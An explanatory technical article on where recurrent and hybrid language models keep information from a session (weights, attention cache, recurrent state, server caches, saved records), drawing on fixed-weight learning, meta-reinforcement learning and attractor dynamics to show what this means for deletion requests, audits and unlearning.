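# Where State Resides in Recurrent and Stateful AI Systems, and What This Means for Audits and Unlearning

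## The places where a running AI system keeps information

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its output depends on the numbers it learned in training and on what it has processed since. A fact that a user types into an assistant can end up in several places: the text of the conversation, arrays of numbers computed from that text, a saved note about the user, and perhaps, much later, the training data of the next model. The rules for writing and clearing information differ from place to place. Anyone who wants to remove the fact, or to check that someone else has removed it, has to know which places hold it.

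### Weights, state and context

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A developer publishes them when it releases an "open-weight" model. In a frozen model, the weights don't change while the model is in use, so they are the same for every request and every user. Most language models that companies serve today are frozen.

While a model runs, its layers also compute many temporary numbers, called activations. The program discards most of them as soon as the next layer has used them, but keeps those that later tokens will need, and these are part of the state. State here means anything, other than the weights and the next input, that affects what the system does next. Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, counts caches and even position counters as state, since a model that resumes with a wrong counter will compute something different. A saved note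 about the user also counts if the system will consult it.

Context is the text a model has processed in the current session, including the operator's instructions, any documents, and the earlier turns. When a request arrives, the model first processes the text it has not yet processed and builds an internal record of it, a step called prefill. It then generates the reply token by token, and each token adds to the record.

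Layers keep this record in two main ways. An attention layer stores a pair of vectors, called a key and a value, for every past token and consults them when it processes a new one. This attention cache, usually called the "KV cache", grows with the text. A recurrent layer instead carries forward a fixed-size set of numbers, its recurrent state, and updates it at every token. Many tokens contribute to the same numbers, so none of the numbers belongs to a particular word. Recurrence is the older idea and uses fewer resources on long texts, while attention is better at retrieving an exact detail from far back. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) notes this tradeoff in explaining why developers now build hybrid models that contain both kinds of layer.

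One general form covers all of these systems:

> output, next state = F(weights, present state, input)

None of this is specific to recurrent layers. In a pure transformer, which uses attention and no recurrence, the state is mainly the cache, and the update adds an entry to it. A transformer partway through a conversation has plenty of state, although engineers sometimes reserve the word "stateful" for recurrent models, which is understandable but misleading.

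### Identical weights, different answers

In a very small example of the general form, the model has two weights, 0.5 and 1.2, and its state is a single number that starts at 0. At each step, the model multiplies its state by 0.5 and adds the input. If the result is above 1.2, it outputs yes; otherwise, it outputs no.

Copy A receives the inputs 4, 0, 0. Copy B receives 0, 0, 0. Then both receive the input 1. A's state has gone from 4 to 2 to 1, and the new input raises it to 1.5, so A outputs yes. B's state goes from 0 to 1, and B outputs no. Someone who examined only the weights would find no difference between the copies.

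If each copy receives two more zeros before the question, A's state at the question is 1.125, which is below the threshold, and both copies answer no. Their states still differ (1.125 against 1), and a slightly different question, such as an input of 1.1, would make their answers differ again. Matching answers to one question are therefore weak evidence of matching states.

Real models generally add some randomness when they choose the next token, so two copies can also differ by chance. Controlled experiments avoid this by comparing the scores the model assigns to candidate answers. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of conversations with the same public text but different private rules about how the assistant should respond. Before the final question, they copied the recurrent state of one conversation into the other and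 left the attention cache alone. As a control, they copied a conversation's own state back into it. The swap shifted the relative score of the two candidate answers. The weights, question and attention cache did not change, so the shift came from the recurrent state. Such a shift may be too small to change the printed answer.

### The stores

The table sets out where information can sit in a deployed system. Some of the stores are absent from some systems.

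| Store | What writes it | How long it lasts | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Training, including any later fine-tuning | As long as someone keeps the file | Retraining, editing or replacing the weights |
| Non-trained buffers shipped with the weights | The developer's code, or statistics that the training program gathers | As long as the file | A corrected or replaced file |
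| Recurrent state | Every token the model processes, its own replies included | The session, or longer if the service saves it | A restart from the initial state; later tokens may fade or overwrite parts of it |
| Attention cache | Every token, with one entry in each attention layer | The session, or longer if the service saves it | Dropping the entries, or the whole cache |
| Server-side caches | Serving software that saves the results of a prefill for reuse | Past the end of the request, by the provider's policy | Expiry, eviction when space runs short, or an operator's purge |
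| Stored text and records | The application, the user, or the model through a tool | Until someone deletes them | Deleting the record along with its copies and search indexes |
| Weights updated during use | Training steps that the system runs on what it processes | One session or indefinitely, depending on the design | Restoring the earlier weights |

Buffers are numbers stored in the model file that training does not adjust the way it adjusts weights, such as tables that encode token positions. Most contain no information about anyone, but some image networks include running averages of the values their layers produced during training, which are a very coarse summary of the training data. A comparison of two model files that skips the buffers could miss a change in behaviour.

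Server-side caches exist because prefill takes a lot of computation. If many requests begin with the same long instructions, the service can compute the attention cache for that opening once and reuse it, which is called prompt caching. The saved cache then remains after the request that produced it has ended.

Stored text is the form of memory users know best. OpenAI's ChatGPT memory, introduced in 2024, saves personal details and preferences, and since 2025 it has also drawn on a user's earlier chats. People can read these records, but the records can also be exposed like those in any other database. Fu and colleagues cite a misconfigured server that left hundreds of millions of assistant messages open to the public in 2026. When the application puts a record into a prompt, the model processes it like any other text, so the attention cache and the recurrent state also hold the information.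 Deleting the record afterward does not remove the information from either of them.

Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, measured how much information a recurrent layer keeps from tokens that the system has discarded. They studied models that answer questions about video, where engineers discard most of the visual tokens partway through the network to save time. They ran each model once on all the tokens and once on only those that a given layer ranked as important, then compared that layer's internal vectors for the important tokens. A larger angle between the vectors from the two runs meant that these tokens had absorbed more from the discarded ones. In one typical setting, the angle was 45.2 degrees for a hybrid model and 22.2 degrees for a transformer. The transformer's angle was well above zero because attention also mixes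 earlier tokens into later ones, so Jiang and colleagues overstate the contrast when they describe attention as memoryless. The two models also differ in size and origin, so the gap may not be due to the recurrent layers alone. Still, the gap grew with depth and with the length of the video, as one would expect if the state were accumulating information.

The last row describes systems whose weights are not frozen. Some researchers call the state of a recurrent layer "fast weights", so a model said to "change its weights as it reads" may only have an ordinary recurrent layer. Opening a new session is a practical way to tell the difference. If the session starts from the changed numbers, the system has updated its weights; if it starts from the original ones, only the state changed.

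### Information from training and information from use

The information in the table comes from two sources, training and use. An assistant that can name the capital of France learned it in training, and that knowledge is stored in the weights. If it can give a particular patient's provisional diagnosis, that is usually because a physician recently typed it in, and the diagnosis is stored in the state. A rough test for a frozen model is to restart it with an empty context and no access to stored records. Any information it can still produce came from training, and the rest came from use.

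The test is only rough because the two kinds work together. The model computes its state from both its weights and the input, so the state can contain information the user never wrote. Fu and colleagues could predict personal attributes, such as an author's age, from recurrent state, although the text need not have mentioned age. The clues were in the text, and the model represented them in a way it had learned in training. Clearing the state would remove the result for that author, but the model could still produce it again from the same text.

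Information can also move between stores. If a company trains its next model on saved conversations, a fact from those conversations becomes part of the weights, and clearing sessions will not remove it. Information often moves the other way too. When a model includes something it learned in training in a reply, the reply becomes part of the context, so the fact is then in both places. A deletion request is therefore incomplete if it specifies a fact but not the store to delete it from.

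### Unlearning, audits and the never-stored state

Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data or knowledge from a trained model's weights. The obvious reference point is a model retrained from scratch without the data, but this is usually too expensive to build. The term does not apply to a request to forget something said in a conversation, because the conversation never changed the weights.

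For conversations, the corresponding reference is the state that the same model would have if it had never processed the item, which Ramesh calls the never-stored state. In Ramesh's example, a physician tells an assistant that a patient has a provisional diagnosis of pneumonia, discusses symptoms and history, and then learns that tests have ruled pneumonia out. The physician wants the assistant to forget the diagnosis and keep the rest. If P is the text before the statement, x is the statement and S is the text after it, the never-stored state is the state the model reaches by processing P and then S. An assistant that replies "I do not remember" may be in a very different state, because the diagnosis may have affected how the model processed everything in S.

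The comparison in the definition holds the model, the arithmetic and the starting state fixed, since different rounding alone can produce slightly different numbers. It also keeps the surviving messages exactly as recorded. If the assistant mentioned pneumonia in one of its own later replies, that mention is part of S and stays, unless the person asking for deletion includes it in the item. Reaching the never-stored state removes the effect of processing x, but the rest of the conversation may still contain hints about it.

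An auditor examines a system to establish what it holds or whether a removal worked. Auditors differ mostly in their access. One may only be able to ask questions and read the answers, another may see the probabilities behind the answers, and a third may read the internal arrays and compare them with a reference run. The weights are a separate thing to inspect, and as the toy model showed, they contain no trace of what happened in a session.

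### Current models with recurrent layers

Some leading open-weight models now use recurrent state, which until recently could be treated as a research topic. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven leading open-weight models as of 22 September 2026, and five of them have recurrent layers. All eleven keep some form of attention that can look up individual tokens, so the five with recurrent layers are hybrids that have both a recurrent state and an attention cache.

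Ramesh mainly tests Kimi Linear, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and runs smaller checks on other recurrent models, including Qwen3.5. Kimi Linear was a fairly small release, but its design has since reached the largest scale. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of it. Alibaba's Qwen team similarly scaled up the architecture of Qwen3.5, which it released in February 2026. Its August model card presents Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B as built on that architecture and as the basis of the company's hosted service, Qwen3.8-Max. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and IBM's Granite 4.0 use Mamba layers, a different family of recurrent layer. Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0* introduced the IBM model as a cheaper option for businesses.

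| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | Latent attention (compressed cache) | Ramesh |
| Kimi K3 | 69 of 93, Kimi Delta Attention | 24, over the full text | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 of 93, Kimi Delta Attention | 24, each selecting up to 2,048 positions | Raschka |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Gated DeltaNet | Gated attention | Fu and colleagues |
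| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 69 of 92, Gated DeltaNet | 23, gated attention | Qwen |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 of 45, Kimi Delta Attention | 11, sparse attention | Tan and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mamba-2 | Some attention layers | Fu and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mamba | Some attention layers | NVIDIA |
| Granite 4.0 | Mamba | Transformer layers | Soule and Bergmann |

The name "Kimi Delta Attention" is a trap for newcomers. Despite the last word, it is a recurrent layer with a fixed-size state.

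The trend is not uniform. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built earlier models with recurrent layers and then went back to using attention throughout. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* groups the successor to Granite 4.0 with "dense, decoder-only models", which suggests an ordinary transformer. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, however, describes the model of that name, released in August 2026, as a preview of Qwen4's architecture. Tan and colleagues list three-quarters of that model's layers as recurrent. Developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish the layer structure, so an outside auditor may not know whether such a model has a recurrent state.

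## How a recurrent network learns and remembers with fixed weights

A recurrent network can learn even after its weights are frozen, because its state carries forward information from earlier inputs. This differs from training, in which a program adjusts the weights, though people often use "learning" and "training" interchangeably. Most of the theory comes from networks of at most a few thousand units, which researchers could analyze in detail. It explains how a network can hold information from a session in its activity alone, and why some of that information fades within a few steps while some remains until another input displaces it.

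### Learning without changing weights

Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate the learning algorithms that normally change weights. The theorem applies to most of the networks and algorithms then in use. They demonstrated it by converting a network that learned by backpropagation into one whose weights never change. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error.

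*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) illustrates the conversion with a single connection, the easiest case to follow. An ordinary connection multiplies a signal by a weight, and a learning rule computes the new weight from the old weight, the signals and the error. Because that rule is a function, a small network can approximate it. The small network's output travels around a recurrent loop so that it is available as the "old weight" at the next step. A unit that multiplies two signals then replaces the original connection, with the input as one signal and the number in the loop as the other. The former weight is now part of the state, and the weights of the larger network encode the rule for changing it. *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (Younger, Conwell and Cotter, 1999) compares the loops to short-term memory.

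Such a network can be trained rather than built by hand. The 2001 paper's main idea is that any recurrent network is already a learner of this kind, though a very bad one when its weights are random, and that ordinary training can improve it. The result depends on the choice of training data. In one experiment, a program picked one of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs (AND, OR, XOR and so on), presented 256 random examples of it, and then switched to another function. At each step the network received the two inputs and the correct answer for the previous step. No single mapping from inputs to outputs does well on such data, so training pushed the weights toward a procedure for working out which function was current.

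Of the designs Younger and colleagues tried, only the LSTM fully succeeded. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with memory cells and gates that control when new information enters a cell. After training, it needed about ten examples to learn a new Boolean function, and a larger version needed about 35 for a family of quadratic functions. In the memory cells of the Boolean network, Younger and colleagues found a four-digit binary code for the sixteen functions. A network trained on a family with three adjustable parameters kept three continuous values. In these tiny networks, someone inspecting the state could read off what the network had learned since the last switch.

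Prokhorov, Feldkamp and Tyukin (2002), in *Adaptive behavior with fixed weights in RNN*, reviewed earlier results and argued that such adaptive behaviour is a natural consequence of prior training. If so, a developer can unintentionally produce a network that learns in use.

### Learning from reward

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, extended the approach to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct answers. In what they called deep meta-reinforcement learning, one algorithm trains the weights, and the trained network's activity then carries out a second algorithm. Four of their experiments used bandit problems, named after the slot machine. The player chooses among several arms with unknown payout rates and has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying arms and using the best one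 found so far.

The network was an LSTM with 48 units. At each step of the basic experiment, it received its last action, the reward and the step number. The program reset the LSTM's state before each episode, which lasted 100 pulls and had two arms with newly drawn payout probabilities. After 20,000 training episodes, Wang and colleagues froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero, then ran 300 new episodes.

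Regret is the expected reward lost by not always pulling the better arm. The frozen network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, and higher regret than Gittins indices, the optimal method for this problem. These figures average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they are better evidence of what this kind of network can achieve than of how a typical one performs. Without the reward input, performance was at chance, as expected if learning within an episode depends on rewards reaching the state.

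In one variation on the experiment, the two arms' payout probabilities always added up to one, so pulling either arm gave information about both. Networks trained on such arms did about as well as Gittins indices on them, but worse than before on independent arms. Training had built an assumption about the type of problem into the weights.

Another variation had eleven arms. One gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the eleventh gave at most 1, but its exact amount identified the arm that gave 5. Pulling the eleventh arm first means a lower immediate reward, 0.55 on average compared with 1.4 for a random pull among the others. The trained network pulled it once and then went straight to the best arm. In a third variation, the reward probabilities drifted, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network's choices fitted a higher learning rate in the fast episodes, so the state held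 information about past evidence and also affected how strongly new evidence counted.

The experiment most like a user telling an assistant a fact a single time had a network choose between two images. In each episode, the same image gave a reward throughout. The test images had never appeared in training. Successful networks chose the rewarded image on every trial after the first, whichever one they had tried first. Success depended a good deal on luck in training, and 43% of the runs with the best configuration reached the maximum score.

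### What the state has to contain

Suppose a bandit has two arms, A and B, and every payout probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each arm before any pull. After w wins and l losses on an arm, the best estimate of its payout probability is (w + 1) / (w + l + 2).

| Event | Arm A: wins, losses | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A wins | 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
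| A wins | 2, 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A wins | 3, 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| State reset | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that an optimal player only has to remember the number of wins and losses for each arm. In a frozen network, those numbers, or something equivalent, exist only in the activity. The reset therefore returns the estimate to 0.5 but leaves the ability to learn intact, so three more wins would bring the estimate back to 0.8.

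An estimate of 0.8 can also come from training. Suppose a second network was trained on machines that often paid out, so it starts each episode as if it had already seen seven wins and one loss. Its starting estimate is also 0.8, and a reset doesn't change it. An auditor who compares only the current estimates can't tell the two networks apart. One further loss would reveal the difference, because the first network's estimate would drop to 4/6, or 0.67, and the second's only to 8/11, or 0.73.

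Removing one item from the state can be harder than it looks in the table. If the arms' probabilities add up to one, three wins on A also lower the estimate for B to 0.2. Restoring only A's estimate would leave evidence of those wins in B's.

To test whether trained LSTMs keep anything like these counts, Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks with known optimal solutions. They then trained small networks to translate the LSTM's state into the optimal player's state and vice versa, and checked whether the translated states led to the right outputs. In most cases the translation worked well in both directions. However, the states of untrained LSTMs often translated about as accurately as those of trained ones. Even a recurrent network with random weights mixes its past inputs into its activity, and a good enough decoder can recover them. Decoding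 something from a state is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) later made the same kind of comparison on a wider range of tasks and found a less exact match. Conventionally trained networks could play a bandit almost optimally while their states fell short of the compact summary an optimal player would keep. Networks with an added part that learned to predict upcoming observations and rewards came closer to it. One likely reason is that a network can have several states for the same estimate. For example, a win followed by a loss gives the same counts as a loss followed by a win, but the two may leave different activity. The state can then contain more about the history than the task requires or the behaviour shows.

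### Learning that continues without a teacher

In all of these experiments, the networks kept receiving rewards or correct answers. Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, tested what happens when these stop. Their networks had between 500 and 3,000 units and produced two kinds of output, both of which fed back into the network: a signal, such as a sine wave, and a "context" value that indexed which signal the network was producing. In the simplest task, pretraining used three waves, with periods of 10, 15 and 20 time units. The weights were then fixed, and the network received the difference between its output and a new wave. It learned to match waves with periods not used in pretraining. This took 50 to 200 time units, compared with at least 30,000 for pretraining.

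The researchers then cut off the error input and held the context at its recent average, and the network kept producing the new wave. Larger networks could do the same with quite irregular periodic signals, and some could imitate a pendulum or a chaotic system.

The method depends on holding the context constant. In the sine-wave task, activity without the error input drifted to a wave close to one from pretraining unless the context was held constant. So part of what the network had learned was in a number that the experimenters fixed from outside. If the units' activity were cleared but that number were kept, the learned wave would probably return.

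### Attractors

The new wave persisted because, with the context held constant, it was an attractor, which means the activity returned to it after a small disturbance. This attractor was a repeating cycle. The simplest kind of attractor is a stable fixed point. A fixed point is a state that the network's update leaves unchanged as long as the input stays the same. If F is the update, h the state and x the input, a fixed point h* satisfies h* = F(h*, x). It is stable if the activity returns to it from nearby states and unstable if the activity moves away. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states from which the activity ends up at that attractor.

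A network with one unit is enough to show all of this:

> next h = tanh(1.5h + x)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With no input (x = 0), the network has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.859. The slope of the update at a fixed point determines whether a small displacement from it grows or shrinks. At 0 the slope is 1.5, so a displacement grows by half at each step and the point is unstable. At the other two points the slope is 0.39, so a displacement shrinks to well under half its size at each step and the points are stable. The positive numbers are one basin and the negative numbers the other.

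Suppose the state is 0 and the network receives the input 1 for a single step. The state becomes 0.762 and then, without further input, 0.815, 0.840, 0.851 and so on toward 0.859, where it stays indefinitely. A single input of 0.1 brings the state to the same value more slowly. The final state therefore shows that the input was positive but not how large it was.

Whether the memory lasts depends on the weight. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the only fixed point is 0, so the state after the same input decays from 0.762 to 0.364, 0.180 and then 0.090.

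A network that has to remember a quantity, such as how favourable a review has been so far, needs more than two fixed points. One solution is a line attractor, which is a one-dimensional set of fixed points. *One step back, two steps forward* (Beer and Barak, 2018) describes each point as standing for one remembered value. The simplest case is next h = h + x, where h is the state and x is the input. Without input, h stays the same, and each input moves it along the line. The weight on h has to be almost exactly 1. At 0.999, the effect of an input falls to 37% after a thousand steps. Younger and colleagues had likewise found in 2001 that a memory cell needs a linear loop with a weight of about 1.0 to store information for long. In a larger network with a line attractor, the activity returns to the line if something pushes it off, but nothing corrects a push along the line, because its effect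 is indistinguishable from that of evidence.

A slow manifold is a region of states in which the network's activity changes so slowly that it can serve as a memory for a while. The memory fades as the activity drifts toward a resting point that is the same whatever the input was.

Hopfield networks, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, use attractors for recall. Their designer chooses the weights so that each stored pattern is a stable fixed point. When the network starts from a damaged or partial version of a pattern, it is inside that pattern's basin, and its activity settles on the full pattern. The weights store the patterns, and the activity only determines which one the network is currently recalling, so resetting the activity ends the recall without deleting any stored pattern.

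### How researchers find fixed points in trained networks

Nobody chooses the fixed points of a trained network, so researchers have to look for them. Running the network until its state stops changing finds only the stable ones. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a search that also finds the unstable ones. They defined q as half the squared speed at which the state would move from a given point. For the one-unit network, the corresponding quantity is half the square of tanh(1.5h) − h. A program starts from many states that the network visits in normal operation and adjusts each one to reduce q. A state where q reaches zero is a fixed point, and one where q is tiny but above zero is a slow point, which may matter just as much over the length of a task.

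The next step is to examine small displacements around each fixed point. At this scale, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly, and its activity separates into independent patterns called modes, each of which grows or shrinks by its own factor per step. A fixed point where most modes shrink and a few grow is a saddle.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three inputs set the matching bit and was supposed to leave the other two unchanged. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single growing mode, which sat between memories. The other two had four growing modes and no obvious use. With stronger pulses, the activity passed closer to a saddle before falling back, until a pulse was strong enough to carry it past the saddle and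 into the next memory. Training, rather than deliberate design, had thus made the large network work much like three copies of the one-unit example.

In the most relevant study for text, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained LSTMs and three other types of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. In each case, a search for fixed points found about 500, spread along a curve. Words like "amazing" pushed the state toward one end, words like "horrible" pushed it toward the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. For an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode lasted about a thousand words, the next two about a hundred, and the rest much less. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few modes could carry information from the start of a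 review to its end.

These results are consistent across network types and datasets, but the task has one yes-or-no answer, and a network can solve it with little more than a running total. A model that has to continue arbitrary text must retain far more information. The analysis also sets the input to zero, as does the 2020 follow-up *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, which started its search from 10,000 visited states. Real text changes the input at every word, but the linear approximation in the 2019 study still predicted the network's next state with little error, which is some reassurance.

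Networks trained on the same task can learn different memory mechanisms. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to hold one noisy stimulus in memory until a second arrived and then respond to the pair. In 703 of them, each memory was a stable fixed point. Another 534 used slow manifolds, 182 used cycles, and 105 used a mix. These proportions depended on how the researchers set up the networks before training, so they don't show how common each mechanism is in other systems.

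The fixed-point networks still performed correctly when the delay was five times as long as in training. The slow-manifold networks worked up to about twice the training delay, then gradually lost the memory. However, the slow-manifold networks tolerated much more noise in the first stimulus. This noise could push a fixed-point network into the wrong basin, where it kept the wrong memory just as firmly.

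### Attractors in language models

The recurrent layers of current language models differ from all of these networks in how the old state enters the new one. There is no squashing function around the loop. In the simplest version, a number in the state follows

> next s = a·s + u

where u comes from the current token and a is a decay factor below 1. Under a constant input, such a state has a single fixed point, u / (1 − a). With a = 0.9 and u = 1, it ends up at 10 whether it starts at 0 or at 100. If two copies start differently and receive the same inputs, the gap between them shrinks by the factor a at every step. A layer of this kind fades. It cannot latch as the one-unit tanh network does, because it has no second resting place.

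Real layers compute the decay factor from their input, so they can hold a value for a long stretch of text and then drop it quickly. When the factor is close to 1, the value barely changes, but nothing restores it after a disturbance. Stacking such layers does not produce a latch either. Under a constant input, the lowest layer settles and gives the layer above it a constant input, so that layer settles too, and so on up the stack. This argument does not cover attention layers, which keep old entries instead of letting them decay.

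A system can latch only if its state passes through a nonlinearity and feeds back into its own next update. Feeding the output of upper layers back into lower ones could create such a loop, and ordinary text generation does create one. Once an assistant has written that it prefers the first of two options, that sentence is part of the input for every later token, which makes further sentences in favour of the first option more likely.

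Repetition is the clearest example. A model that has written the same phrase several times becomes more likely to write it again. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes a repetition loop as a well that gets deeper while the model is in it. The paper condenses about 200 others into a list of parallels between language models and physical systems, each labeled as proved, measured or conjectured. Methods that Farid derived from the theory get models out of loops, but they do not yet work better than the best fixed setting for output randomness.

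*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) examines what happens when someone disturbs a model that is repeatedly processing its own text. The paper qualifies the comparison with classical recurrent networks because the visible state is text, the model usually picks words partly at random, and the experimenter decides whether new text replaces the old or is added to it. Any attractors would therefore belong to the whole loop, not to the model alone. For removing information, the choice between replacing and adding text matters most. If new text is added, changing the subject leaves the original statement in the context, where the model can use it at any later point.

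Other work uses "attractor" for something that happens between a model's layers as it processes a single token. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls this direction "vertical" and the direction from one generated token to the next "horizontal". Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so passing through the layers does not repeat the same update, and the definition of a fixed point does not carry over directly. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) reports that prompts about the same subject, such as the Python programming language, end up close together at certain layers, and calls its attractor account of this "meaningful (or at worst, plausible)". The clustering was observed, but it is not a memory of anything earlier in a session.

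The best measurements come from recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, which apply the same update repeatedly by running one block of layers several times on the same text before producing an output. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) examined a released looped model, Huginn, and counted a token as settled once its internal vector changed by less than 2% per pass. The vectors tended toward fixed points. The number of passes needed to settle varied between tokens and depended little on a token's position in the text. In tests on a set of school mathematics problems, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found circling and steady drifting as well as convergence. According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), it is still unclear whether such motion is useful or only slow residual movement.

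A fixed point in a looped model is close to the opposite of a latch. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a design in which the looped state starts as random noise and receives the input again on every pass. The aim is for the result to depend on the input and not on the starting noise. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) also treats stable fixed points as desirable, because extra passes then don't change the answer. To the extent that this works, the loop's final state doesn't depend on its starting state. Such a model keeps information from earlier tokens in its attention cache.

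There is fairly good evidence that activity settles within looped models, and good evidence that ordinary generation can get stuck. Neither shows that a user's statement becomes an attractor in the recurrent state of a hybrid model such as Kimi Linear or Qwen3.5. A direct test would put a statement into the state, disturb the state slightly, and check whether the state returns to what it was before the disturbance while the model reads unrelated text. No published study appears to have done this. For the linear layers alone, the mathematics suggests that the state would not return.

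### Reset, displacement and decay

Resetting the state to its starting values removes what the network learned in use, whichever mechanism stored it. It also removes everything else from the session. In the bandit, a reset meant to delete the estimate for one arm also deletes the estimate for the other.

A reset also has to be complete. If a program sets the one-unit tanh network to 0.001 instead of 0, the remainder at first grows by about half at each step and reaches 0.84 after twenty steps, so the supposedly deleted memory returns almost in full. An incomplete reset matters less in a linear layer with decay, where a small remainder shrinks.

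Displacement means using an input to push the activity out of a basin. The table shows the activity of the one-unit network when it starts at its positive memory and receives a single negative input, with no input afterward.

| | State after an input of −1 | State after an input of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the input | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| Immediately after it | 0.280 | −0.209 |
| One step later | 0.397 | −0.304 |
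| Two steps later | 0.534 | −0.426 |
| Eventually | 0.859 | −0.859 |

The memory recovers a few steps after the weaker input, but an auditor who looked at the state right after that input might conclude that the memory had been mostly removed. The stronger input removes the old memory but leaves the opposite one in its place. No input of this kind reliably leaves the state at 0, where it would be if nothing had been stored, because activity on either side of 0 moves away from it.

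Displacement can be selective. In Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network, a pulse changes one bit and leaves the other two alone. However, the pulse can only set that bit to +1 or −1, and cannot return it to its state before it was ever set. Telling an assistant to disregard an earlier remark is similarly limited, because the instruction is another input and the resulting state reflects both the remark and the instruction.

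Waiting clears only memories that fade, and a memory held at a stable fixed point does not. For those that do fade, the time needed depends on the slowest mode. In the Yelp network, a mode with a time constant of a thousand words would still retain 84% of a word's effect after a review of average length, and would take about 4,600 words to reduce it to 1%. The modes that last about a hundred words would take about 460.

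In a hybrid language model, an item from an earlier statement may fade from the recurrent state over time. The attention layers still keep their entries for that statement, and each time the model mentions the item in a reply, it writes the item into the recurrent state again.

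## How attention layers and recurrent layers store the past

A hybrid model passes every token through both kinds of layer. An attention layer gives the token its own entry in a cache, while a recurrent layer adds it to a matrix that holds all the earlier tokens. This difference causes the tradeoff between memory use and exact recall.

### The attention cache

A token reaches a layer as a vector, a list of numbers that the layers below computed. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It appends the key and the value to the cache, then uses the query to read the cache.

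Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, break the read into three steps. The layer first takes the dot product of the query with every cached key, which gives a high score when the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output is the average of the cached values under these weights:

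> output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ)

Real attention layers also scale the scores and run several such lookups, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own queries, though several heads may share keys and values.

An attention layer doesn't change a key-value cache entry after writing it. Later tokens add their own entries and affect only how much weight the old ones get. Above the first layer, each key and value is computed from a vector that already includes information from earlier tokens, so the entry for one word can reflect a sentence from much further back.

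Some attention layers limit what they keep or what they read. A sliding-window layer keeps only the most recent entries. He and Garner (2025), in *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention*, contrast this with query-aware sparse attention, which reads only the entries most likely to matter for the current query. A query-aware layer still has to keep its whole cache, because a later query may select any entry. The number of entries a layer reads is therefore a poor guide to how many it stores.

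### Rebuilding the cache

A program can delete a cache and recompute it from the text, because the keys and values depend only on the text and the fixed weights. It can also recompute the cache from the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer adds its result to. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the sizes of the two for Gemma 3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google. The cache holds a key and a value for each of the 4 heads in each of the 34 layers. Each key or value has 256 two-byte numbers, so the cache takes up 136 KB per token. A single residual vector has 2,560 numbers and takes up 5 KB.

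The researchers also generated 30 tokens with each of six small models, once with the cache and once by reprocessing the whole text at every step. For each model, the two outputs were identical.

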